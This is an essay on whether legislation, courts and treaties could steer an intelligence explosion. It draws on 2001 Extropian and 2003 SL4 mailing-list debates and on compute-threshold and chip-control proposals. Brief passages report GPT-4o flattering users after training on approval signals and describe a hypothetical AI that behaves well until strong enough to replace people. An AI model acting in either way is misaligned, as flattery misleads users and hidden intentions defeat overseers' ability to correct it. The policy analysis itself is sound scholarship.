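# Can law steer a technological singularity, or will the owners of AI bend it?

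## What it would mean for law to steer a singularity

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world faster than people can predict or keep up with. Nobody knows whether one will happen. Since the early 2000s, people who think one might happen have argued over whether legislatures, courts and treaties could guide it. A recurring answer is no, because the technology's owners would bend the law to suit themselves. Assessing that answer requires knowing what kind of event the law would face and what guiding it would involve.

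### The event and its speed

The term "singularity" became popular largely through the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained why he chose the term. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing need become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change so much that what lies beyond is harder to know. Vinge thought greater-than-human intelligence could come from AI, computer networks, close links between brains and machines, or improvements to human biology. A statute about AI research would not cover most of the routes other than AI.

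The AI route usually runs through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and capability grows ever faster. The phrase comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual activities would design even better machines. He wrote that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

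Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual way to model this loop. Let A stand for an AI system's capability, and suppose that the rate at which A grows depends on how large A already is:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant. When r equals 1, capability grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. When r is greater than 1, each gain speeds up the next so strongly that capability approaches infinity at a finite date. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, though Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite; the model would stop fitting reality before then. He also shows that this singularity occurs only if the generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero. A compulsory wait of fixed length between AI generations would therefore rule it out in the model, though capability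 could still rise enormously at each step.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define such an explosion as years of advances compressed into months or less. The group includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to trigger an explosion but are probably getting close. Using estimates based on historical data from three subfields of AI, they calculate that full automation could raise the pace of progress tenfold within about a year and a half. The calculation assumes that research keeps producing gains at the estimated rate and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power or data, slows progress. They call the uncertainty substantial.

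A soft takeoff is an intelligence explosion that lasts years or decades, and a hard takeoff is one that lasts hours to weeks, though definitions vary. Vinge's talk said a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning signs. In a later essay, excerpted by Gizmodo, he cited the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm as one reason to think this possible. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, allows a hard takeoff to last months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, adds a "moderate" takeoff of months or years between a slow one and a fast one.

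How fast a takeoff happens matters more for law than what it is called. A hard takeoff could begin and end between two sittings of a parliament. A soft one would leave time for elections, court cases and budgets, but legislation at its usual pace might still be too slow. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, technology would advance by a decade's worth at the current rate during the year it took to pass a bill.

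### Four things law might try to do

To steer a singularity could mean any of four things, and a law that achieved one of them might do nothing for the rest.

The simplest aim is to prevent or delay a singularity through a ban. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, cites as precedents the red lines against human cloning and against biological and chemical weapons. He also cites a late 2025 statement, with about 68,000 signatures, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Ord lists milder versions: an enforced pause whenever systems reach a set level of capability, or a limit on how much capability may rise in a month.

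A legislature could instead license the work and set safety conditions on it, as legislatures do with nuclear power stations. A regulator could then refuse or withdraw the licence. Chan and colleagues suggest that a government might, for instance, require companies to monitor their automated research closely, or to let independent auditors test a new system before the company uses it, even internally. In practice a licence can become a ban, because a condition that nobody knows how to meet stops the work until somebody finds a way to meet it.

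Property and tax law govern how the gains are divided, and those gains could be vast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a world with enough material abundance to give everyone a way of life that today's billionaires would envy. Whether everyone got it would depend on who owned the machines and what the owners owed everyone else. If legislatures do nothing, existing property law gives the proceeds to the owners. A government that wanted a different outcome would have to tax the profits or take a public stake.

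Last, law might keep the owners answerable. Owners here are the companies, governments or individuals who decide how to use the strongest AI systems, whether or not they hold shares. Law would hold them answerable through a constitution, in the broad sense of the rules that let a court overrule a president or let voters remove one. Those rules have to bind governments as well as companies, since a government may build the strongest system itself or take it over from the company that did. Chan and colleagues propose that governments buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, publish key information about the AI systems they use, and require those systems to follow the law. The third proposal is a form of law-following AI, which is designed to refuse unlawful orders, including those from its owner.

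A single capable developer, in any country, can defeat a ban by ignoring it. A tax only has to reach the owners within one government's jurisdiction, and it can work after a singularity as well as before. So law might still divide the gains from a singularity even if no law could delay it.

### Shaping, evading and defying

People who dislike a law have several options besides obeying it. One is to shape the law, which means getting rules written, weakened, delayed or interpreted in their favour. For example, a parcel company whose vans need somewhere to stop may lobby the city council until the parking rules exempt delivery vans. Shaping the law in this way is often legal.

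If the council holds firm, the company may let its drivers park on the yellow lines and add the fines to the price of a delivery. It would then be evading the law, which means avoiding a rule's effect while the rule stays in force. A company can do this by paying the penalty, finding a gap in the wording, dragging out the proceedings or moving somewhere else. Chesterman warns that a prohibition on advanced AI might lead to evasion on a larger scale by driving the work underground or offshore.

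Or the driver may defy the law, which means breaking it openly because nobody can enforce it. For example, the driver may block the street in front of a traffic warden, tear up the ticket and do the same the next day, because the city cannot move the van and the company does not fear the courts.

If a company lobbies to weaken a city's parking rules, the city can change how councillors deal with lobbyists. If the company keeps breaking the rules and paying the fines, the city can raise the fines until they deter it. If the company openly refuses to pay, the city needs force or the help of people the company depends on. Firms routinely lobby and pay fines, but they seldom openly defy enforcement. Anyone who argues that a singularity would change this has to explain why.

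### Two arguments that law would fail

Two separate arguments lead to the conclusion that law cannot steer a singularity, and it is easy to run them together.

One of them, which can be called the race argument, rests on competition and speed. Vinge thinks advanced AI promises such an advantage in trade and war that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. On this argument, lawmakers who tried anyway would be too slow. Fairfield's *Runaway Technology* raises the worry that law becomes obsolete as it falls behind ever faster technology. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or dishonest. Even if every company obeyed every statute, the statutes would still cover outdated systems, or systems in the wrong country.

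The owners argument is about the people in charge. Versions of it circulated on internet mailing lists from 2001, and the dispute around the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's critique of 2003 turned on much the same worry. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. A few rich organisations will own the strongest AI systems.
2. Their interests will differ from the public's.
3. They will have the means to shape, evade or defy the law.
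4. Whatever has held powerful people to the law so far will no longer hold them.

Therefore, people cannot rely on law to steer a singularity.

The owners argument does not depend on fast progress or competition. It would apply just as strongly if one company ran the only laboratory in the world capable of the work and progress took forty years, although the race argument would no longer apply. If there were a hard takeoff among a dozen competing firms, all run by people of perfect civic virtue, only the race argument would apply. Fixing one problem may even worsen the other. A power to slow AI research might calm a race, but Chan and colleagues point out that a government could abuse a badly designed power of that kind to hold back every company except a favoured one.

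Apart from the AI, premises 1 to 3 also describe the oil and tobacco industries. A few rich firms hold much of the business, want things that the public does not want, and can pay for lobbyists, lawyers and a head office abroad. Premise 3 is easy to satisfy, because it requires only that owners be able to shape, evade *or* defy the law, and a tobacco company can do the first by lobbying. People complain about the results, often with good reason, but oil and tobacco firms also pay taxes, lose lawsuits and print warnings against their wishes. If the owners argument stopped at premise 3, it could show at most that governments would manage a singularity about as well as they manage oil.

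Premise 4 makes a singularity a special case. A company that defied court orders today would soon have to deal with police officers, banks that froze its accounts and employees who stopped coming to work. Under premise 4, the owner of sufficiently advanced AI would not have to worry about any of them. Chan and colleagues give two reasons for taking this possibility seriously. The first is that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. The second is that if machines carry out the key functions of a state, anyone who wants to seize power needs the consent of fewer people. They add that these effects are uncertain, and that distributing AI widely could help preserve the checks.

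Chesterman observes that licensing, liability and sanctions all presume that the state can compel obedience. He is concerned about a superintelligence that escapes human control altogether, but premise 4 would be just as troubling if the machine did exactly what its owner told it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to take a growing part in writing, interpreting and enforcing the law. If they do, whoever controls the agents may also gain some control over enforcement, and the enforcers could end up working for the companies they are supposed to police.

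Readers can check premises 1 to 3 against the companies and statutes of 2026. Premise 4 is a forecast, so it can only be judged indirectly, by examining why powerful people obey the law now and how many of those reasons AI could remove.

The conclusion that people cannot rely on law is also weaker than the claim that law is useless. Nobody should rely on a smoke alarm that fails one night in ten, but a house is much safer with it than without it. Similarly, the owners argument could be sound even if some laws work some of the time, against some owners, or for one purpose, such as taxation, but not another. A single statute that an AI company obeyed against its own interest would show that law is not useless, but it would not refute the owners argument, and a single statute that lobbyists had gutted would not prove it.

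How often a law can fail and still count as reliable depends on how much harm a failure does. If a parking rule fails, the city can try again next year. Chan and colleagues warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, it may be too late to act. If so, a law with even a modest chance of failing is too unreliable to depend on. Yet they ask governments to start building more legal safeguards now, which makes sense only if an unreliable law can still be worth having.

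## The Extropians' debate of 2001 over who would own the singularity

Between 27 December 2001 and 1 January 2002, members of the Extropians' internet mailing list argued about who would own the singularity and what the law might do about it. The Extropians were a group of technology enthusiasts who hoped to escape ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. Most wanted far less government, and some wanted none.

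### Who the Extropians were

The group formed around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More, then a philosophy student in California, started with a fellow student in 1988. The name was meant to suggest the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder. The mailing list followed in 1991. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier describe the Extropians as the libertarian wing of transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings radically through technology. Some Extropians would have kept a minimal state to run the police and the currency. Most preferred anarcho-capitalism, in which private firms supply police and national defence, and private contracts protect property.

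Such people disliked the state making the rules for everyone, but not necessarily law itself. Hughes (2002) recounts in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that the magazine published an essay on "Privately Produced Law", the idea that rules and judges could come from the market.

Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew some Extropians, wrote in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that the vast majority of them wanted to abolish government totally or almost totally. Hughes gives slightly less sweeping figures from a survey of list members in February and March 2002. Of those who answered, 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15% held other views, most of which favoured a minimal state. More's official Extropian principles, which he rewrote in 2000 to support the rule of law, were milder than the members' views.

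Not everyone who expected a singularity shared these politics. When Hughes sent an early version of his essay to the list, Yudkowsky (2002), a researcher at the Singularity Institute, objected that people working towards a singularity were a separate group within transhumanism and that some of them were on the left.

### Rich nerds and lawyer-bots

The debate about ownership began when list member Spike Jones asked for alternatives to a hard takeoff, a very rapid singularity. Molloy (2001), in *Who Owns The Singularity?*, replied that some "very rich nerds" would have the first chance to decide how the change happened. If they chose relinquishment, Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up certain dangerous technologies, he expected a move towards a police state. He also worried that lawsuits were multiplying fast enough to smother innovation. He wrote that the law might instead "appropriate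 AI", with "lawyer-bots running everything", and suggested that this had perhaps happened already.

The remark about rich nerds is a rough version of the owners argument's first premise, that a few rich organisations will own the strongest systems. Molloy may have used "appropriate" to mean that the state would take control of AI, but the joke about lawyer-bots suggests he was thinking of lawyers adopting it for themselves. He was certainly not asking for safety rules, since in the same message he called the idea of "friendly" AI perhaps the greatest obstacle to building advanced AI at all.

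The joke caught the attention of Adrian Tymes (2001), who worked for a subsidiary of West, the dominant publisher of American court decisions. He had proposed that his employer build a program to predict the outcome of a case from the known facts and the evidence each side could probably obtain. The subsidiary's technology chief liked the idea but did not want lawyers to have to click through hundreds or thousands of menus to describe a case. Tymes doubted that the software of the time could read ordinary English well enough to replace the menus.

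He also told the list that his employer, West, held the copyright on the reference system that most American lawyers used, and so "they think they own the law". Michael Butler (2001) joked in reply that the firm at least owned the page breaks and line numbers.

### What West owned

Butler's joke drew on a long lawsuit. Nobody in the United States holds copyright in the words of a federal judge's decision. But lawyers cite decisions by volume and page, and they usually cited West's volumes. A rival could publish every decision and still have an inferior product if its customers could not tell where West's pages began and ended.

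In *West Publishing v. Mead Data Central* (1986), a federal appeals court sided with West against the company that ran the Lexis database. Another appeals court took the opposite view in *Matthew Bender v. West Publishing* (1998), holding that rivals could show where West's pages fell because West had put no creative work into the numbering. In 1999 the Supreme Court declined to hear West's appeal. So by the time Butler made his joke, West had lost much of its claim to the page breaks.

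West's editors also wrote headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a decision, and sorted them by topic using key numbers. Greg Burch (2001), vice-president of the Extropy Institute, thought the key numbers were a first, primitive step towards a form of law that AI could reason about. They recorded legal conclusions without linking them to the facts behind them, so he wanted a standard notation for the facts as well. He thought West had the best motive to pay for this work but was slow to innovate, perhaps because it had long been a monopoly.

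In 2020 West's parent company, by then called Thomson Reuters, sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to sell an AI search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court decisions. Ross had trained the system on memos that a contractor had prepared using West's headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He rejected its fair use defence, largely because Ross meant to compete with West's own product. That June a federal appeals court agreed to review whether the headnotes deserved copyright and whether Ross's use was fair.

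These cases suggest that West had a strong position as an owner but no control over the judges. It won its claim to page numbers in one court and lost it in another, and its parent later won on headnotes. West owned some useful things attached to the law, which Tymes called owning the law.

### Clear law and good lawyers

Molloy thought a monopoly would innovate quickly enough if it had to. In his reply to Burch, he imagined Microsoft or West patenting software for automated legal reasoning, then using the profits and the technology to build lawyer-bots that could win in court. He thought West was already well on the way to owning the singularity.

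Tymes disagreed because he knew the firm well. He described West's own engineers as incompetent as a group, and said this was why West had bought the company he worked for. He also said that West had no concept of AI, was very reluctant even to write down specifications, and saw no need for any defence beyond the legal system.

He added, in brackets, that if the law is clear and people know the facts, the outcome is more or less settled, however good the lawyer. This is a serious objection to the idea that owners can win any case they like. Suppose a contract requires a company to pay $1 million by Friday, and the bank's records show that it paid nothing. An excellent lawyer may delay the judgment but will struggle to change it.

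The objection is weaker where the law is new. No statute settled whether a company could train an AI system on somebody else's headnotes. Bibas left most of the dispute to a jury in 2023, then changed his mind in 2025 and decided much of it himself. When a judge can reasonably rule either way, a better lawyer makes more difference. An owner can also spend money earlier, to influence the wording of the law, and then benefit from a perfectly clear rule.

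### The price of a lawsuit

Another poster, using the name Reason, thought that laws did not work as intended. Tymes agreed that laws gave an illusion of working, but said that large corporations believed the illusion enough to act on it. Reason (2001) disagreed, writing that no senior executive he had spoken to believed the laws worked, though all of them tried hard to keep up the illusion in public.

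He thought companies liked the system anyway because it made costs predictable. If another company would have to spend X to start a lawsuit, a company that does it less than X worth of harm is probably safe, because suing would cost the victim more than the harm did. But the company must avoid giving anyone the chance to win far more than X.

Suppose that starting a suit costs $200,000. A software firm copies part of a competitor's database, which costs the competitor $150,000. Even if the competitor were certain to recover the full amount, suing would leave it $50,000 worse off, so it would probably send an angry letter instead. If the copying had cost it $5 million, a suit with an even chance of success would bring in $2.3 million on average after the $200,000 expense, and the software firm could expect to be sued.

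The second calculation includes something that Reason left out, which is the chance of losing. If p is the victim's chance of winning and D is the amount at stake, suing pays on average only when

pD > X

With an even chance of winning, D has to exceed $400,000 before a $200,000 lawsuit is worthwhile. With a near-certain win, D has to be only a little over $200,000. Unclear law can therefore double the harm a company gets away with, even if nobody bribes or lobbies anyone. Clear law, of the kind Tymes described, brings the limit back down towards X.

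Reason's evidence was a set of private conversations that readers cannot check. But firms have to consider what a lawsuit would cost, whether their executives respect the law or think it is a sham.

Reason's rule ignores that being sued is expensive too. Ross Intelligence closed in early 2021, four years before Bibas ruled against it, and said the lawsuit had stopped it from raising money. A rich company, even one in the right, can use the cost of litigation to deter lawsuits from those it harms and to hurt smaller companies that harm it.

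The rule also stops working when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has an AI system with a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but a court cannot take more than the developer has, so the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million. If it expects to earn $500 million from the system, going ahead looks profitable. Reason's executives would be careful not to lose a large lawsuit, but bankruptcy limits how careful they need to be. The threat of a lawsuit does almost nothing to deter them from risking a disaster that might destroy the courts too.

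Reason himself wanted to get rid of almost all existing law. His ideal society would have three simple rules, against coercion, against harm and in favour of personal responsibility. Judges picked at random from the local population would decide each case subjectively, without precedents. He admitted that this would take a revolution. It would also destroy the predictability that he had just said made the existing system work for companies, since nobody could guess what a random neighbour would award.

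Samantha Atkins (2001) saw the same habits in business but objected to them more than Reason, who treated the price of a lawsuit as a fact of commercial life. She wrote that laws had become partly a means of moving tokens around, regardless of real value or "any real justice", and she thought law was supposed to serve a different purpose. By tokens she meant money, which she thought people too easily mistook for wealth. She also believed intellectual property law had done tremendous damage to creativity.

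### Whether Microsoft owned the law

A couple of hours after Atkins wrote, Molloy returned to the question of ownership. He argued that a company needs money and the right alliances to own AI, but does not need to understand it, just as a person can own a fleet of Rolls-Royces without knowing how an engine works. He added that West was wrong to believe it owned the law: "Everyone knows that Microsoft owns the law." He followed this with a little typed face with copyright signs for eyes.

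The joke was topical. The federal government and a group of states had sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting its monopoly in operating systems, and in 2000 a judge ordered the company to split in two. In June 2001 an appeals court threw out that order but unanimously upheld the finding that Microsoft had broken the law. The Justice Department then gave up on a break-up and in November agreed to a settlement that required Microsoft to share technical information with competitors and give computer makers more freedom. Nine states refused to sign because they thought the terms too weak. The case was still at this stage when Molloy wrote, and a judge approved most of the settlement a year later.

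Two courts found that the company had broken the law, which would not have happened if it owned the law. But it still avoided the penalty it feared most, which helps explain why the joke worked. The case gives some support to the premise that owners can weaken the law's effect on them, but not to the idea that they can ignore the law.

Molloy's next remark is harder to interpret. He praised Tymes's point about clear law and concluded that nothing, "not even a technological singularity", could evade the law. He then suggested that AI research might become illegal, in which case only outlaws would pursue real AI, echoing the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The two statements cannot both be literally true, because outlaws who kept building AI would be evading the law.

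He was probably joking about Microsoft and exaggerating something he believed about the singularity. Less than an hour later, in a parallel thread, he wrote without emoticons that the singularity would first have to "successfully navigate the legal system". He compared American litigation to the game in Hermann Hesse's novel *Magister Ludi*, a game that he said decided everyone's place in society. He seems to have thought that law was powerful but that a ban would stop only respectable researchers.

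Tymes answered him that afternoon. He pointed out that somebody has to understand engines before anyone can build a car. He allowed that West could buy that understanding, but he saw no profit for West, at that time, in buying into nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. The most he could imagine was that West might build lawyer-bots, that the source code would leak, and that somebody else would turn it into general AI. He thought West probably could not trace the result well enough to claim it, and that reality tends to win when it conflicts with the law.

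Molloy turned out to be right that money can buy a place in AI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and much more later, and it gained from OpenAI's models without having to invent them. But as Tymes's leaked code illustrates, the person who controls a powerful system may not be the person with legal title to it, since a stolen copy would run just as well for the thief.

### Competing countries, or one treaty

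The parallel thread had begun with complaints about American justice, and the British science-fiction writer Charles Stross joined it on New Year's Day. In *Re: some U.S. observations and notes*, Stross (2002) agreed in principle that the singularity would have to get past the legal system, but he said Molloy was mistaking the United States for the entire world. Stross guessed that advanced AI would probably appear in the United States first, though only by a few months.

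Other countries had different laws, lobbies and customs. He gave the example of research on cloning and embryonic stem cells, which parts of Europe allowed while the American government had, he said, imposed a near-total ban. This was an overstatement, because President Bush had restricted federal money for stem-cell research in August 2001, but researchers with private money could carry on. Still, the rules did differ between countries, and a scientist who disliked the American ones could consider moving.

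Stross's best hope was therefore that many competing jurisdictions would reach different conclusions and refuse to enforce one another's laws. He most feared that the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, or a similar body would draft a treaty that imposed the same guidelines on everyone. He thought such treaties tended to be restrictive. Programmers had a recent reason to share his suspicion, since a 1996 WIPO treaty had led to an American law against tools for breaking copy protection.

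Anyone who wants law to steer a singularity has reason to want the treaty that Stross feared, because it would make it harder for owners to evade the law by moving. The disagreement between countries that he hoped for would help them do so. His message is more encouraging for regulators than he intended, since he would have had no reason to worry about a treaty if law were helpless against advanced AI.

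### What the posters wanted from law

The Extropians mostly discussed law as something that might stop a singularity, and they mostly treated that as a threat. Molloy feared a ban and Stross feared a treaty. Tymes hoped his prediction program would lower the cost of being sued for something one had not done, which he thought was among the biggest obstacles to research in the United States. Reason wanted to know how much harm a company could do before someone sued.

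The Extropians were good at noticing what rich companies might do with law. A company with Molloy's lawyer-bots might win nearly every case, and so get what it wanted without defying the courts. This would work only if its opponents had no lawyer-bots of their own and the law was vague enough for clever argument to matter.

If everyone had the bots, companies might behave better. Suppose that software cut the cost of starting a lawsuit from $200,000 to $20,000. The competitor that lost $150,000 when a firm copied its database would then have good reason to sue, which would discourage the firm from copying it. Tymes wanted cheaper law mainly to help innocent defendants, but it would have helped injured plaintiffs too.

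The public hardly appears in the discussion. Reason's rule was about companies that harm other companies, which usually have lawyers and enough at stake to use them. An AI company might instead do $100 of harm to each of a million people, or $100 million in total, but none of them would spend even $20,000 to recover $100. American law has ways to deal with this, including class actions, which combine many small claims into one lawsuit, and regulators, which can act when no single victim would. The Extropians were unlikely to ask for a regulator because they wanted to abolish most of the state.

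## The 2003 dispute over regulating AI against its owners' interests

On 9 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, sent an attack on the Singularity Institute to two mailing lists, including SL4, whose members mostly wanted a singularity and discussed how to make it go well. The Institute was a small non-profit that hoped to build the first superhuman AI and to make it "Friendly", meaning roughly that it would want what was good for people. Unlike the Extropians, who had worried about what law might do to AI, Hibbard worried about what AI's owners would do to everyone else without law.

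### Why Hibbard wanted regulation

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, expected wealthy and powerful people to see a singularity coming and to manipulate it, through the machine's values, to keep their wealth and power. He thought AI would depend on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and repeats those that score well on some measure. He expected the organisation that paid for the machine to choose that measure, with corporations choosing profit and governments choosing political and military power.

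Hibbard agreed that the important ideas would come from individual researchers, many of whom meant well. But he argued that wealthy organisations would read those ideas in journals, buy them or hire the people who had them, and that a government might seize them. The strongest AI would run on a $5 billion computer that only a wealthy organisation could afford, not on the $5,000 computer on a researcher's desk. Hibbard concluded that nobody could make such organisations serve the public unless a strong public movement pushed the government to regulate them, with an agency to monitor AI development.

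In his essay *Should Standard Oil Own the Roads?* (2003), he explained why he thought so much was at stake. He argued that the highest IQ in history is only about twice the average, whereas the largest trucks and computers are thousands of times larger than average ones, so nobody is clever enough to dominate everyone else by brainpower alone. Machines could end that rough equality, and he feared "totalitarian rule by a few".

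Hibbard therefore accepted the first two premises of the owners argument, that a few rich organisations will own the strongest AI and that their interests will differ from the public's. He inferred from the owners' power that law was necessary, whereas others infer that it is futile. Both could be right, because the owners' power could make law more necessary and also more likely to fail. To show that law would work, Hibbard had to rely on the public movement.

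### The Institute's objections

The critique targeted the Institute's main design document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in which Yudkowsky (2001) predicted that any regulations Congress enforced would be "completely unworkable". He trusted the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to solve the problem. He thought politicians would prefer rules that sounded absolute, like the unbreakable laws that govern robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, and that such rules rested on a misunderstanding of how AI would think.

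Yudkowsky had disliked the idea of regulation for some time. In *Principle of Nonsuppression* (1999), he warned that anyone who campaigned for a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". In 2000 the Institute's director, Brian Atkins, asked whether the government was going to watch every line of code that every hacker typed.

Yudkowsky argued more carefully in the design document that, to be useful, a review board must understand AI better than at least one leading project, though not necessarily better than the best researchers. If nine laboratories are more competent than the board and a tenth is less competent, the board may improve the tenth but interfere with the other nine. Yudkowsky expected such a board to do more harm than good.

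The effect of regulation depends on what the board can do. If it tells all ten laboratories how to build their systems, it may make nine of those systems worse. If it can only refuse permission, it can stop the tenth laboratory without redesigning anyone's work, although it may delay the others. Yudkowsky also thought that a single bad project could destroy the world, which would make stopping one worth long delays elsewhere.

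He also doubted that a court could verify compliance. A law can require programmers to write modular code, meaning code in separate, well-organised parts, but a programmer who does not understand the idea will write code that only looks modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and that a court could check. Few safety laws could meet both conditions. For example, a fire inspector can check that a hotel has sprinklers, but sprinklers do not guarantee that guests will survive a fire.

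Yudkowsky answered Hibbard's critique the next day, disputing that the danger existed. "There is nothing to fight over," he wrote. He argued that giving an AI a full understanding of morality would be extremely hard, and he could hardly believe that anyone who had learned to do it would use the skill for something as petty as profit. Anyone who tried without that understanding would lose control of the AI and might destroy the world by accident, so he described people fighting over the AI's values as fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

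He had responded similarly to the fear that only the rich would benefit. He wrote in the design document that a Friendly superintelligence would not care how many "green pieces of paper" anyone owned. He imagined it offering each person a six-billionth share of the Solar System.

If Yudkowsky was right, the second premise of the owners argument hardly matters, because owners with selfish aims would never get what they wanted. But he assumed that anyone with the skill to control an AI would also have the decency to use it fairly, which need not be true. Hibbard, who had never said that building safe AI was easy, replied that an AI built to maximise profit might empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and that one built for military victory might kill many people.

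Yudkowsky conceded that he might write the matter off as "ordinary politics" if powerful organisations owned programs that had major social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves. Such programs were not the kind of AI he worried about. According to Chan and colleagues, the AI of 2026 still fits his description of those programs, though perhaps not for much longer.

### One enforceable regulation

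On 26 May Yudkowsky asked Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said no advocate of AI regulation had yet met this challenge. Three days later Hibbard sent him a regulation, warning that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement.

Under Hibbard's rule, any machine that learned and could perform at least N mathematical operations a second would have to start with "human happiness" as its only value. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would learn to increase it. Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10^15. He wanted a number high enough to exclude ordinary software but low enough to include anything much more intelligent than a person. The owner of a harmless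 learning program that needed more speed could ask for an exemption and let inspectors see how it was used.

He offered two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could develop learning machines above the limit. In the milder version, the government would also license private projects and embed inspectors in their design teams, somewhat as Anthropic and OpenAI promised in 2026 to admit embedded evaluators voluntarily. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that a design was safe. Treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the limit, and an international body would coordinate inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

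To catch cheats, Hibbard looked to the chip factories, which are far scarcer than chips. Manufacturers would build a control into every chip faster than N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000. If such a chip detected that it was part of a large cluster working on a single problem, it would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. A still stricter law would allow only certified, inspected server centres to buy chips that fast. Slower chips would need no control, because

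M × N/M = N

and so a cheat who used them would have to wire together more than 1,000 or 10,000 of them to reach the limit. Hibbard expected somebody to notice.

Yudkowsky attacked the happiness clause at once. He wrote that an AI could satisfy it with a drug or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and that it would behave well until it was strong enough to replace people with the mannequins. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long run, such as freedom, friends and enough to eat. He gave the example that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

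A small piece of later evidence favours Yudkowsky. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings. Training the model on signs of approval had made it better at getting them. This was the same kind of mistake as the mannequins, though far less extreme, and nobody at OpenAI had wanted it.

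Even so, Hibbard had met half of the challenge. Inspectors could enforce a limit on computing power whatever condition Congress attached to it, so the hardware rule could work without the happiness clause. Yudkowsky was right about the clause but dismissed the rest of the proposal too quickly, and by 2026 he was arguing for legal limits himself.

The chip control drew on a technology Hibbard had criticized. Computer companies were planning to build copyright protection into hardware, and Hibbard had argued in his Standard Oil essay that this would give institutions much greater control over individuals and help monopolies exclude competitors. He now wanted something very similar in every fast chip. Whoever issued the certificates would decide which companies could build advanced AI, and an owner with connections to the issuer might get its own cluster approved and a competitor's refused.

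### Hibbard's limit and present hardware

When Hibbard wrote, the fastest supercomputer in the world was Japan's Earth Simulator, which filled a large hall and performed about 4 × 10^13 operations a second. His limit was 25 times that speed. He expected the first intelligent machine to appear in a similar hall.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, performs about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in AI training. A single chip comes within about 1% of Hibbard's N, and Nvidia's later B200 performs more than twice as many operations a second as the H100. A law that used N today would cover a single university server.

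Hibbard's threshold for chip controls would reach even further. With M at 1,000, it would apply to any chip faster than 10^12 operations a second, a speed he thought was plenty for the computers people keep near them. By Apple's figures, the part of a recent iPhone that runs AI software runs at about 35 times that speed.

These comparisons depend on what counts as an operation. The H100 is fastest when it works with short, imprecise numbers. With the long numbers that scientists use to simulate the weather, it reaches at most 7% of N, or about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second. Hibbard's draft did not specify the precision, so the owner of an H100 could have argued in court that the chip was far below the limit.

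The European Union chose a different kind of number. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing a systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties, if training it used more than 10^25 operations in total. A machine running exactly at Hibbard's limit would take

10^25 / 10^15 = 10^10 seconds

to do that much work, which is about 317 years. Ten thousand such machines could do it in 12 days.

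A developer could evade a speed limit by staying just below N and running the machine for longer. A limit on total operations would prevent this, but the developer could look for methods that get more capability out of each operation. Either limit goes out of date as chips and methods improve, so somebody must have the power to change it. The European Commission has that power. Hibbard expected professionals to refine his proposal, but he did not say who would revise N once it was law.

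### What owners could hide

Hibbard listed some weaknesses in his own plan. In one example, Saddam Hussein, then in hiding, spends four truckloads of $100 bills on a million PlayStation 2 consoles and some brilliant AI designers. Each console could perform about 6 × 10^9 operations a second, too few to require a control chip, but together they would have about six times the computing power that Hibbard wanted to forbid.

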